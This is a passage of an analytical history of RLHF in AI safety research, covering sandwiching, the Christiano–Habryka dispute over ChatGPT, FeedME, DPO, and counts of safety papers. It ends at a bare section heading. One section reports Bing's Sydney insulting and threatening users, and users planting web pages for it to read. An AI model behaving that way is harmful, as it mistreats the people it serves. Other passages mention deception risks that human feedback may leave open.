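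InstructGPT's labellers mostly judged things they understood. Cotra wanted people to work on cases where the labellers didn't, which are closer to the long-term problem. In her scheme, called sandwiching, the model is capable of showing more knowledge than the people training it but less than experts. GPT-3, for example, had been trained on a great deal of medical writing but gave advice like a stranger on the internet. People without medical training would try to get it to advise as well as its knowledge allowed. Experts would take no part in the training, so that their judgement could serve as a check on the result.

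Cotra opened by saying that this was her own view, that Open Philanthropy was very uncertain whether to make such work a priority, and that it wasn't taking applications. That was in early 2021, before Open Philanthropy invited proposals later that year for alignment research on deep learning systems. The call covered four topics: techniques for enhancing human feedback, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), honest AI, and measuring risks. An application wouldn't reveal whether the researcher found Cotra's argument convincing or needed a grant. But Open Philanthropy wasn't pushing everyone towards RLHF, since applicants could choose other topics, and under the feedback topic it wanted improvements on RLHF.

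Some readers of the proposal raised the incentive problem immediately. One critic expected projects that judged themselves only by human feedback to produce the most impressive demonstrations and attract investors, because they train models to look good to people, including investors. Cotra answered that successful sandwiching would impress machine-learning researchers more than plain human feedback would. Another reader thought the proposal was among the most promising he had seen, but worried that people who took it up would only prove that they could make large models useful, and that a laboratory would then hire them to do that. These objections date from 2021, well before ChatGPT, so the incentive-driven explanation isn't just hindsight.

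### Hiring as a safety measure

Both of OpenAI's 2022 statements end by inviting readers to apply for jobs. In the second, Leike and his co-authors give a safety reason for wanting more people, which is that aligning AGI could be so difficult that it would take all of humanity working together. OpenAI also hoped that InstructGPT would encourage other companies to invest more in alignment and lead users to expect more of the models they bought.

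This makes the two explanations hard to separate. If a laboratory hired twenty engineers to improve RLHF, the incentive-driven explanation would be that the field moved towards RLHF because the salaries drew people in. A safety researcher at the laboratory might agree and add that this was the plan, because she wanted more people working on alignment and a method that companies would pay for was a way to get them. The salaries would then be an incentive for the engineers, but she would have hired them because of a safety argument.

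The laboratory's reason for creating a job may differ from the applicant's reason for taking it. A laboratory that hires for the sake of safety should also hire for safety work that customers don't need. The August statement says that OpenAI was "currently underinvested" in robustness and interpretability and invites specialists in both to apply. The shortage fits the view that money had gone first to work the product could use. The invitation suggests that at least the alignment team wanted to correct this, though it doesn't show that OpenAI had set aside money to do so.

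Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) argue in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that a good reputation for safety probably helps a company attract talented staff and customers. They counted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and classed 31 (39%) as work on enhancing human feedback. They point out that RLHF also makes models more useful and helps keep chatbots from offending people, so companies had several reasons to pay for it.

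But besides RLHF, that category includes debate and amplification, which Delaney and colleagues considered too undeveloped to help with current products. The next largest category, with 19 papers, was mechanistic interpretability, whose value to customers is less obvious. We also can't infer anyone's motives from the count, because Delaney and colleagues looked only at corporate incentives and set aside the values of companies' staff and leaders. The study shows that companies had incentives to work on human feedback, which few people would dispute.

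### Three reasons from people who expected RLHF to fail

In a 2022 discussion of AI takeover, someone asked why safety-minded people worked on RLHF, given the criticism that it teaches brittle preferences and leaves room for deception. Someone replied with three reasons, and began by conceding that many of the people who had worked on human feedback, "certainly including Paul" Christiano, agreed that human feedback alone would probably lead to AI systems taking over. So their reason for choosing it can't have been that results had shown it would make very capable systems safe.

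The first reason was that the alternatives were worse. A laboratory could instead train a system on rewards that a computer can calculate, such as winning games or proving theorems, and hope that it would become helpful once it was clever enough. Some safety researchers wanted laboratories to use human judgement rather than these easy rewards. The second reason was that debate, recursive reward modelling and similar schemes can't be tested until human feedback works fairly well. The third was that human feedback gives researchers a realistic baseline for testing new methods, since beating a system trained without it would show little.

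The reply is a second-hand summary of other people's motives, as its writer acknowledged. Its second reason matches what Christiano and OpenAI's team said themselves. None of the three reasons quite fits the evidence-driven explanation, since none depends on RLHF having reduced any risk, but they aren't about pay or products either. The first is about influence over laboratories, which would have been much harder to gain with a method they had no use for.

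The second and third reasons also apply only until human feedback works well enough to build on and to serve as a baseline. After that, improving it does little for either purpose. The writer thought that point had come and advised safety researchers against spending much more time refining plain human feedback. Most of the practitioners the writer had talked to largely agreed. By then, though, OpenAI's default models depended on human feedback, so the company still needed people to refine it.

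## 2022 and 2023: the dispute over RLHF after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that it had trained with RLHF, on 30 November 2022. On 25 January 2023, Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. In it, he defended his work on RLHF against people who thought it had brought dangerous AI closer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, disagreed in the comments, and the two argued into February.

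The main disagreement was over Christiano's claim that RLHF "is just not that important to the bottom line right now". Christiano thought imitation training worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix many obvious problems. Habryka replied that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. If Habryka was right, safety researchers had supplied what turned GPT-3 into the most successful AI product so far.

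### Was RLHF the difference?

Habryka argued that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck. He said earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their makers couldn't stop them from saying controversial things, and he thought RLHF gave developers much finer control over this than SFT did. He also said that companies had taken a year and a half after GPT-3 to produce ChatGPT. The gap was closer to two and a half years, which helps his case, because competitors had even longer to find a simpler method.

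Habryka also said that no other laboratory focused on capabilities (what AI systems can do, as opposed to how safely they do it) had set up its own RLHF training. He excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He wanted to see RLHF teams that had no connection with Christiano, and DeepMind's Sparrow doesn't qualify because Geoffrey Irving worked on it.

Christiano thought other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to software developers, but it trained ChatGPT to talk directly with ordinary users, and anyone could try it easily. The public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, so ChatGPT came as a shock. He expected that shock to arrive with GPT-4 at the latest. He also thought that earlier chatbots had failed because their underlying models were much weaker, and that ChatGPT would have had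 a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it to imitate good conversations.

The two accounts can largely be reconciled. Another participant in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* gave the example of a company with two founders, neither of whom would have started it alone. Each founder can therefore be credited with the company's full value, so their separate contributions add up to twice that value. ChatGPT may similarly have needed a strong model, a free chat window and some training that kept it from embarrassing OpenAI. Habryka and Christiano would then both be right about what was necessary, but would still disagree about whether anything else could have replaced RLHF.

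### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

OpenAI's API offered two models that came close to testing this. The table shows how they relate to GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

| Model | Underlying model | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | None |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Imitation of human-written answers and of top-rated model outputs |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | SFT, then reinforcement learning against a reward model |
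| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | SFT and RLHF on conversations |

Habryka's first claim was too strong, because OpenAI had also replaced the underlying model between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 comes closer to isolating the effect of RLHF.

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME. Labellers rated models' answers from 1 to 7, and OpenAI trained the new model to imitate the answers that got a 7, along with answers people had written. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 using RLHF with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

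The two methods can lead to different results even with the same labellers. Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and let $a(y)$ be the probability that a labeller gives that answer the top rating. If a model samples its own answers and learns to imitate the top-rated ones perfectly, its new probabilities are

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,a(y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)\,a(y')}$$

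Suppose a model gives an excellent answer 20% of the time, a decent one 70% of the time and an offensive one 10% of the time, and is then trained to imitate the answers that labellers rate 7. If labellers give every excellent or decent answer a 7, the model ends up with 22% excellent answers and 78% decent ones. Further rounds change nothing, because the ratings don't distinguish excellent from decent. If labellers instead give a 7 to every excellent answer but only a third of the decent ones, the share of excellent answers rises to 46% after one round and 72% after two. A reward model can score an excellent answer above a decent one even when both are good enough for a 7, so reinforcement learning can keep improving the model after imitation no longer does.

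Imitation in practice also doesn't match the formula exactly. A model trained only on good examples gets no direct penalty for a bad answer, whereas RLHF gives a low reward to any bad answer the reward model detects.

Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount. Another person in the discussion, who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year, saw the big improvement between davinci and text-davinci-002 and a much less clear one after that. A third had run small Turing tests, in which people try to tell a machine from a person, with text-davinci-002 and found it unimpressive. He thought ChatGPT was plainly better at dialogue on the day it came out, though he said he might have prompted the older model badly. ChatGPT also seemed able to keep track of a longer conversation, which probably had nothing to do with RLHF.

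Differences in data make all these comparisons hard to interpret. OpenAI said it generally trained each model on the best datasets it had at the time, so text-davinci-003 may have had better training data as well as a different training method, which would exaggerate the benefit of RLHF.

On the other hand, the small gap between the two models may understate what RLHF contributed. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* asked Jan Leike which models had written the top-rated answers for FeedME, and Leike reportedly answered, "A mix of previously trained models." If some of those were RLHF models, text-davinci-002 had learned to copy their outputs. Leike didn't say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models, so outsiders couldn't tell how large any understatement was.

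A controlled test would train two copies of one model on the same requests, with the same labellers and budget. One copy would imitate its own top-rated answers, and the other would train against a reward model. A commenter on the same post suggested comparing OpenAI's three models systematically, but later conceded that researchers would have to train new models because nobody outside OpenAI knew what data it had used.

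Both methods also depend on people rating a model's answers. Some researchers in the discussion counted FeedME as a kind of reinforcement learning, because a model produces answers and then learns from the ones that scored well. So if text-davinci-002 was nearly as good as its successor, the reinforcement learning step added little, but human feedback may still have added a lot.

### A widespread mistake about which model used RLHF

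For much of 2022, many people thought text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. The pseudonymous researcher Janus, who wrote *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, noticed that it kept giving the same few answers with great confidence, and blamed RLHF in the title of an earlier post. Janus discussed this with dozens of people over several months, and none of them objected. Then several well-informed people told Janus that OpenAI had used a different method.

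Because people mistook text-davinci-002 for an RLHF model, informal opinions about RLHF from that year are poor evidence. Anyone who concluded that RLHF worked because they liked the model, or that RLHF was harmful because they disliked its repetitiveness, was judging a model that OpenAI had trained by imitation. RLHF models are similarly repetitive, as Janus notes, but critics had been citing the wrong example.

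People dispute whether OpenAI encouraged the mistake. *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, a forum post from about 2025, accuses the company of deliberate deception. A reply points out that OpenAI never explicitly claimed the two were the same, though readers could easily think so and the company did little to correct them. OpenAI had disclosed the different method in the footnote to its January 2022 announcement, which makes an outright lie hard to prove. The accuser then made the weaker charge that OpenAI had been extremely misleading for ten months, which is fair because a footnote is easy to miss.

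### Bing's Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal name, and it insulted and threatened some users. Habryka thought this behavior might settle the dispute over RLHF.

Habryka's reasoning in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* depended on a guess he attributed to Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that Microsoft had trained Sydney on chat transcripts without RLHF. If so, Habryka said, a large company had spent months on the next best method and produced something "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would have to fix Sydney with RLHF.

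In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that Sydney ran on GPT-4. This rules out the explanation that Sydney behaved badly because its underlying model was weaker than ChatGPT's. But Habryka's argument depends on how Microsoft fine-tuned the model, which the confirmation did not reveal.

Even if Gwern guessed correctly, Sydney was a poor test of imitation training. It could search the web, and some users deliberately put pages online for it to find, which ChatGPT's users couldn't do at the time. Sydney also often repeated itself. One participant pointed out that text-davinci-002 and an early 2022 version of LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, didn't have this fault, although neither was trained with RLHF. This suggests that Microsoft did the training badly, and Habryka agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation. But he was willing to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with supervised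 training alone, it would still fail much more seriously than ChatGPT.

Sydney did draw attention to a weakness in Christiano's evidence. He had seen comparisons of typical answers to ordinary requests, but a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst answers. Suppose two chatbots each have a million conversations a day. One says something outrageous in one conversation in 10,000 and the other in one in a million. Their average quality would be almost identical, but the first would produce a hundred potential scandals a day and the second would produce one.

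Another participant guessed that RLHF was only modestly better than SFT at producing good answers but had a larger advantage in avoiding bad ones. That would explain why Christiano saw little difference and Habryka saw a large one, although the participant called the guess "pretty uninformed". The InstructGPT paper gives the guess little support, because its human raters judged the SFT model the least toxic. No one in the discussion had data on how often otherwise identical SFT and RLHF models fail when people try to provoke bad answers.

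### The efficiency argument

Habryka also recalled Christiano arguing to him before ChatGPT that RLHF probably wasn't a commercial bottleneck. If it were, Christiano reasoned, researchers who wanted more capable and profitable AI would already have been working on it, and they weren't.

Habryka warned that he might be misremembering this. Christiano neither confirmed nor denied it in his reply. He said instead that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later and that it was useful to do it earlier. Christiano may not have made quite this argument, but it is worth considering because it would also affect how we explain why others took up RLHF late. If RLHF had no great commercial value before ChatGPT, companies had no reason to rush into it.

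The argument assumes that companies quickly recognise valuable methods and can then use them. But a company could easily have overlooked RLHF or been unable to hire people who could use it. RLHF required a large language model, trained labellers and people who could make an unstable training process work, and most people with that experience had worked at OpenAI.

ChatGPT's success shows that companies had overlooked something valuable, but it doesn't show that RLHF was what they had overlooked. If Christiano is right about the chat window, then for most of 2022 OpenAI and its competitors had models good enough to amaze the public and didn't put them on a simple, free website. That would be an even more obvious missed opportunity than RLHF, since a website is far easier to build. Either way, the AI industry in 2022 was too inefficient for us to infer a method's value from how few companies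 used it.

ChatGPT therefore weakens the efficiency argument but does not prove Habryka's conclusion. The product would probably have succeeded whether RLHF was essential or good imitation training would have been enough, so its success barely favors one possibility over the other.

Other companies' response is also ambiguous. By October 2023, according to Interconnects' *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF* (2023), companies that had doubted RLHF, such as Cohere, were trying hard to hire engineers to build it. They may have realized that RLHF had been valuable all along, or they may have been copying everything about a successful product because they couldn't tell which part had made it successful.

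### The capabilities objection

Habryka worried that RLHF had done harm. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside had already warned in 2022 about safety work that speeds up capabilities. A method might make each model better behaved but also attract investment and bring much more powerful systems sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control them. On this view, researchers should weigh the harm against the benefit, and improving a model's behaviour isn't enough to justify working on a method.

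Christiano agreed that a safety researcher should have to justify work on RLHF by showing that it addresses important failures. But he thought the harm from speeding up AI was small. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI and aren't trying to accelerate it, so he expected them to account for little of its progress. He also compared holding back RLHF to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes would make the public oppose new ones.

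Christiano also replied that a delay might not last. If developers didn't use RLHF, people would underestimate what language models could do, and investors would spend less on them. When somebody made the models useful, spending would jump and progress would be more abrupt. He preferred that training a transformative system cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because that would leave less room for a sudden increase in spending. He also expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers could study systems close to being dangerous, so extra years with weak models would help them less than extra years later.

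This reply is plausible, but it depends on how people would have spent the extra time. A government that used three more quiet years to prepare rules for AI would gain from the delay even if progress was faster afterwards. One of Christiano's critics similarly asked whether people couldn't simply decide not to rush ahead when the time came.

Another critic argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and was harmful if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that most scientific work speeds up things that would have happened eventually, and that this can matter a great deal. He's right that the dilemma fails, but the harm can also come sooner, because developing RLHF earlier brings forward its commercial uses as well as the research that builds on it.

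Habryka estimated that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano called this unreasonable at first, and objected that if every influence on the industry were that large, together they would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He later corrected himself, because it is variances that add up when influences are independent, not the effects themselves. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, then a hundred independent influences could each move it by $10 billion:

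$$100\times(\$10\text{ billion})^2=(\$100\text{ billion})^2$$

Habryka also turned out to be counting all investment in AI, which he guessed was $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. An extra $10 billion is 2% to 5% of that, and Christiano said he'd probably agree. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought eight to sixteen, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI. In early February, after the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

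These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half its impact to RLHF, which on his original numbers means at least four to eight weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early language models as well as RLHF, had sped up AI development by a few days. Neither had measured the effect, so their numbers mainly show how much they disagreed. Habryka was more worried that ChatGPT had drawn Microsoft and Google into a race, which would make AI harder to regulate, and estimates in weeks don't measure that.

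### What people intended, and why others followed

All of this concerns RLHF's effects. Even if Habryka were right about every one of them, that wouldn't show that RLHF's developers had worked on it to make money, just as drivers going faster after an engineer invents better brakes wouldn't show that she wanted faster cars. People can also seek profits and fail to make any, so a lack of profit wouldn't rule out that motive.

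Habryka's recollections bear more directly on what the researchers intended. He said that for two years before ChatGPT he had argued with people about whether RLHF removed a commercial bottleneck, and that this was the main disagreement about whether the work was good or bad. Its defenders thought it didn't. If he remembers correctly, they justified their research partly on the grounds that it would not be very profitable, an argument that people drawn to it by product demand would be unlikely to make. His account is fairly good evidence because he was a critic of the work. Still, the defenders may have wanted to believe that work they enjoyed was harmless, and they could have wanted jobs or publications while thinking the method had little commercial value.

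The two men also disagreed about John Schulman, whose team Christiano thought had built ChatGPT. Christiano said that Schulman wanted to make useful things and would have built something equally good without the earlier work on RLHF. Habryka thought Schulman cared about safety and would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had convinced him that it removed a commercial bottleneck. Both were guessing at Schulman's motives, and Christiano, who defended RLHF, attributed the more commercial motive to him.

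Why others followed depends on what they believed about RLHF, whether or not they were right. A manager who wrongly thought that RLHF had made ChatGPT succeed would hire the same engineers as one who had good evidence for it. Cohere looked for engineers after ChatGPT's release, as we would expect whether it was responding to product demand or had been persuaded by the results.

Companies' choices after they had experience with RLHF are more informative. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that in 2024 companies that kept their methods private were using many stages of RLHF, and that by 2025 large-scale reinforcement learning had become the centre of training. If companies had adopted RLHF only because ChatGPT used it, and imitation worked almost as well, they should eventually have dropped the expensive reinforcement learning step. Christiano had expected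 RLHF to become more important over time, so its growth doesn't refute what he said about ChatGPT. It also doesn't fully support the method that he and his colleagues developed, because much of the newer training rewards answers that a computer can check without human judgement, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

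## 2023 to 2025: who joined the research, and what they could afford to study

AI safety's share of papers at the main AI conferences rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. These figures come from *Whose Safety?*, a 2026 preprint by Silva and Serena Oduro, which sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. *Whose Safety?* tested whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, but its counts are also useful for tracing RLHF. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, outpacing the growth of the conferences.

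Silva counted a paper as safety research only if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Over the six years, 761 of the 2,182 safety papers (34.9%) were on interpretability. Another 422 (19.3%) were on red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its faults, and 398 (18.2%) were on alignment training, the category closest to RLHF. Even if all 398 used human feedback, it did not dominate safety research at these conferences. Only 113 papers were on scalable oversight, which Christiano and Leike had wanted RLHF to lead to.

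The mix of topics changed a great deal. The numbers of papers in this table come from multiplying Silva's percentages by the yearly totals.

| Topic | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting and understanding models | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (about 417) |
| Attacking, constraining or testing models, including alignment training | 18% (6) | 60% (about 770) |
| Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (about 8) |
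| Everything else | 9% (3) | 7% (about 88) |

Researchers published slightly more work on agent foundations in 2025 than in 2020, but its share of papers fell sharply because they published so many more on other topics. These few papers are a poor measure of how much theory people were doing, since MIRI kept most of its research private and others wrote on forums.

The counts have weaknesses. Language models labelled the papers from titles and abstracts alone, and Silva left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. A second language model agreed with the first on 98% of decisions about which papers deserved a closer look. It agreed on only 85% of decisions about whether safety or ethics was a main goal of the paper, and much of that agreement could have come by chance. The 2020 sample has only 34 papers, so relabelling one changes a topic's share by three percentage points.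 Such errors could easily change the count of agent foundations papers from six to four, but they couldn't explain the rise in total papers from 34 to 1,282.

Some of the rise came from the growth of language-model research as a whole. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,105 language-model papers at 77 computer science conferences in 2020, 3,854 in 2023 and 7,109 in 2024. That is a sixfold increase in four years, while the safety papers Silva counted increased seventeenfold. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different conferences, but safety research seems to have grown much more than the boom in language models would explain.

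If safety is defined more broadly, there was much less of a shift to RLHF to explain. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023. The number published each year had been rising since 2016, long before ChatGPT, and the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. The review cites InstructGPT as an example of one of its eight kinds of safety work.

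### Newcomers and converts

Most of the people who wrote safety papers for these conferences in 2025 can't have been doing so in 2020. If every paper had four authors, the 34 papers from 2020 had at most 136 different authors, while the 1,282 papers from 2025 had 5,128 author slots. Even if all 136 people had each worked on five safety papers in 2025, they would have filled 680 slots, or 13%.

Some of the others were students, some were established researchers from other parts of machine learning, and some had been writing about safety for years on forums or at workshops. An established researcher who moves from translation to alignment is new to the safety field, so her move is no evidence of whether people who had worked on side effects or safe interruption changed their minds.

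Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, come closer to measuring people. They collected 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 2020 to 2025. Of the 20,690 authors, 4,564 (22%) had written more than one of the papers. The other 78% appear once, so they can't have switched safety topics within this set.

That figure probably exaggerates how many people worked on safety only briefly. Someone who published a first safety paper in 2025 had not had time to write a second, and Roytburg and Miller's data leave out two of that year's largest conferences. They also define safety more broadly than Silva does. Silva examined 1,882 of the papers they classed as safety, agreed on only 27%, and put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller wanted to show that safety and ethics researchers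 rarely work together, and they did not track changes of topic.

Measuring conversion would require listing everyone who published on side effects, interruption or agent foundations before 2018 and recording what each worked on in every later year. The result would help explain the early researchers' choices, but they were too few to account for most of the growth after 2023. That growth depended mainly on what attracted newcomers and what they were able to do.

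### What a university group could run

Before 2023, a university group that wanted to study RLHF on a good language model couldn't train GPT-3 further by reinforcement learning, because OpenAI let outsiders send text to the model but not change its parameters freely. The group also had to collect human comparisons and needed compute. OpenAI's larger summarising model had taken about 320 GPU-days.

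Companies removed the first obstacle by releasing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Meta gave researchers access to its Llama models in February 2023 and released Llama 2 more widely in July. OpenAI had already published its labellers' comparisons of summaries, and Anthropic had published its crowdworkers' comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harm. University researchers soon made their own datasets, such as BeaverTails, a set of human preferences for safety, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists as a 2023 conference paper. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) dates the first open-source RLHF software to about the time of the early versions of Claude.

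In May 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimization (DPO). It simplified training by using algebra to remove the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning.

Ordinary RLHF looks for the policy that earns the most reward after the KL penalty. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

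$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

This policy starts from the SFT model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because that would mean scoring every possible answer. But we can turn the formula around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

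$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between the rewards of two answers to the same request. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels out. If a labeller prefers B to A, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(B\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(B\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(A\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(A\mid x)}\right)$$

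where $\pi_\phi$ is the model in training. This is the loss for a reward model, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores. Researchers can therefore train the policy on the comparisons directly, with much the same software that they use for SFT.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start the policy is identical to the SFT model, so both logarithms are zero, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. For the formula to give B a 75% chance, the probability of B relative to A must rise by a factor of $e^{11}$, or about 60,000. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, so if B has fifty words and A's probability stays the same, each word of B needs to become only about 25% more likely on average.

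Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs much less memory and computation than standard RLHF. A standard RLHF run keeps up to four models in memory: the policy, the original supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, the reward model and another model that estimates future rewards. It also has to generate new answers throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and the SFT model, and it trains on existing answers.

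Later in 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used DPO to train a model with seven billion parameters. It reported that training took a few hours on 16 GPUs, or less than three GPU-days. These GPUs were faster than the ones OpenAI had used in 2020, which explains part of the reduction in GPU-days. The preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people, which made them cheap but meant the research relied on a company's RLHF-trained product.

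A drawback of working from existing answers is that a model trained with DPO on a fixed set of comparisons can drift towards answers that nobody has judged. In the 2017 Pong experiment, the agent similarly learned only part of its goal when researchers collected every comparison at the start. With DPO, researchers can collect new comparisons and train the model again.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summaries and dialogue, using comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had published, and reported that it did at least as well as reinforcement learning. They mostly used GPT-4 to compare the answers. Their work gave newcomers a way to take part in the research, but the results were about the quality of answers, so they gave no more reason than InstructGPT had to think that human feedback would prevent deception or resistance to shutdown.

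DPO trains on feedback, though it isn't strictly RLHF. Its success suggests the comparisons mattered more than the reinforcement learning. This doesn't settle Habryka and Christiano's dispute over imitation, because DPO, unlike imitation, directly makes rejected answers less likely.

### Did cheap tools or rewards bring the newcomers?

If cost had been holding people back, cheaper tools would have produced a surge in research on human feedback, but so would jobs, grants and interest from companies after ChatGPT. The surge is about equally probable under both explanations, so it is little evidence for one over the other.

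The dates don't help much in choosing between the explanations either. ChatGPT, Llama and DPO all appeared within about six months. Conference papers take months to write and review, so work inspired by any of the three would mostly have appeared from late 2023 onwards. Silva's count jumps from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, which is consistent with all of them. It is also consistent with the evidence-driven explanation, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed many researchers for the first time what models trained on human feedback could do.

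Interpretability research offers better evidence about the role of product demand. It benefits from open weights as much as RLHF research does, since researchers need access to a model's parameters to study them, but its commercial benefits are less obvious. Papers on interpreting and understanding models rose from 19 in 2020 to about 417 in 2025. Product demand is unlikely to explain most of that growth, so much of the surge in safety research would probably have happened without it. The group that includes alignment training and red-teaming grew much faster, from 6 papers to about 770, so product demand may have added to the effect of cheaper tools there. But the difference in growth rates is very uncertain because that group started with only six papers.

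A stronger test would be to examine universities that already had large computing clusters in 2021 and could have trained their own models and paid for labels. If cost was the main obstacle, these universities should have taken up human feedback before poorer ones did. If they also waited until after ChatGPT's release, something other than cost was holding them back.

### Companies and universities

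Delaney and colleagues, who had classified 39% of three companies' safety papers as work on enhancing human feedback, also assessed what companies stood to gain from each topic. They considered regulation as well as reputation and usefulness. RLHF may also help companies comply with regulation, by reducing answers that a regulator would forbid, such as advice on committing crimes.

They expected companies to gain less from reducing a system's tendency to seek power, because a system that avoids acquiring resources might also be less useful. They found three papers on that topic and none on controlling models that might be working against their developers. This pattern fits the incentive-driven explanation, but it would also appear if researchers found it easier to study problems that existing models had.

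Interpretability fits less well, since it was the second most common topic even though it had little to offer most customers. Delaney and colleagues suggested that impressive work might help a company hire technical staff, or that the interest came from the values and history of Anthropic, which had produced most of the interpretability papers.

Their numbers are approximate. They corrected an earlier version because faults in their code had excluded some relevant papers. A reader who knew DeepMind's interpretability research then complained that the data missed about half of it. The researchers replied that they had included only papers that the companies listed on their websites or whose titles contained certain keywords, and that adding others by hand would be unfair to the other companies. Ten more interpretability papers would have lowered human feedback's share from 39% to 34%, still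 the largest of any topic.

The count also leaves out research the companies didn't publish. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company can help its competitors by publishing safety research that also makes models more capable. RLHF is an obvious example, so companies may have been doing more of it than they published.

AI companies gave safety a larger share of their generative AI research than universities did, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). The study covers papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and by six leading American universities. It divides the credit for each paper according to where its authors worked. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Another set of totals in the study gives 20% and 14%, so the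 size of the gap is uncertain.

Strauss and colleagues found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias. Their alignment category includes research on deception and power-seeking as well as RLHF. Product demand could explain this difference, because only the companies had models to sell. Unequal access to compute could also explain it, because before 2023 few universities could have trained a large model on human feedback.

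If cost had held universities back, they should have caught up after 2023, once open weights and DPO had arrived, whereas a gap caused by product demand should have lasted. There are signs that universities caught up in language-model research as a whole. Xia and colleagues found that large companies published the most papers in the early years, with Google first or second every year from 2019 to 2023, but that universities such as Tsinghua and Nanyang Technological University had overtaken them by 2024. They thought open models were probably part of the reason. But their ranking covers every use of language models, so it doesn't show whether universities also caught up in research on human feedback.

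More specific evidence for incentives comes from the harms that companies chose to study. Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers for particular risks. About 1.6% of companies' papers mentioned inaccuracies such as invented facts and coding errors, compared with 0.8% of universities' papers. Only 0.5% of companies' papers mentioned misinformation and related abuses such as spam, compared with 1.5% of universities'. Customers quickly notice code that doesn't work, while misinformation mostly harms people who aren't paying for the model, so we'd expect this pattern if product demand influenced which problems companies studied. However, the companies' figures are based on only 24 and 8 papers, and companies and universities devoted about the same share of their papers to flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour.

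Strauss and colleagues criticize the companies and argue that commercial incentives increasingly shape the companies' research. But they attribute the focus on alignment both to money and to a belief, common among people at these companies, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Twenty per cent of OpenAI's compute

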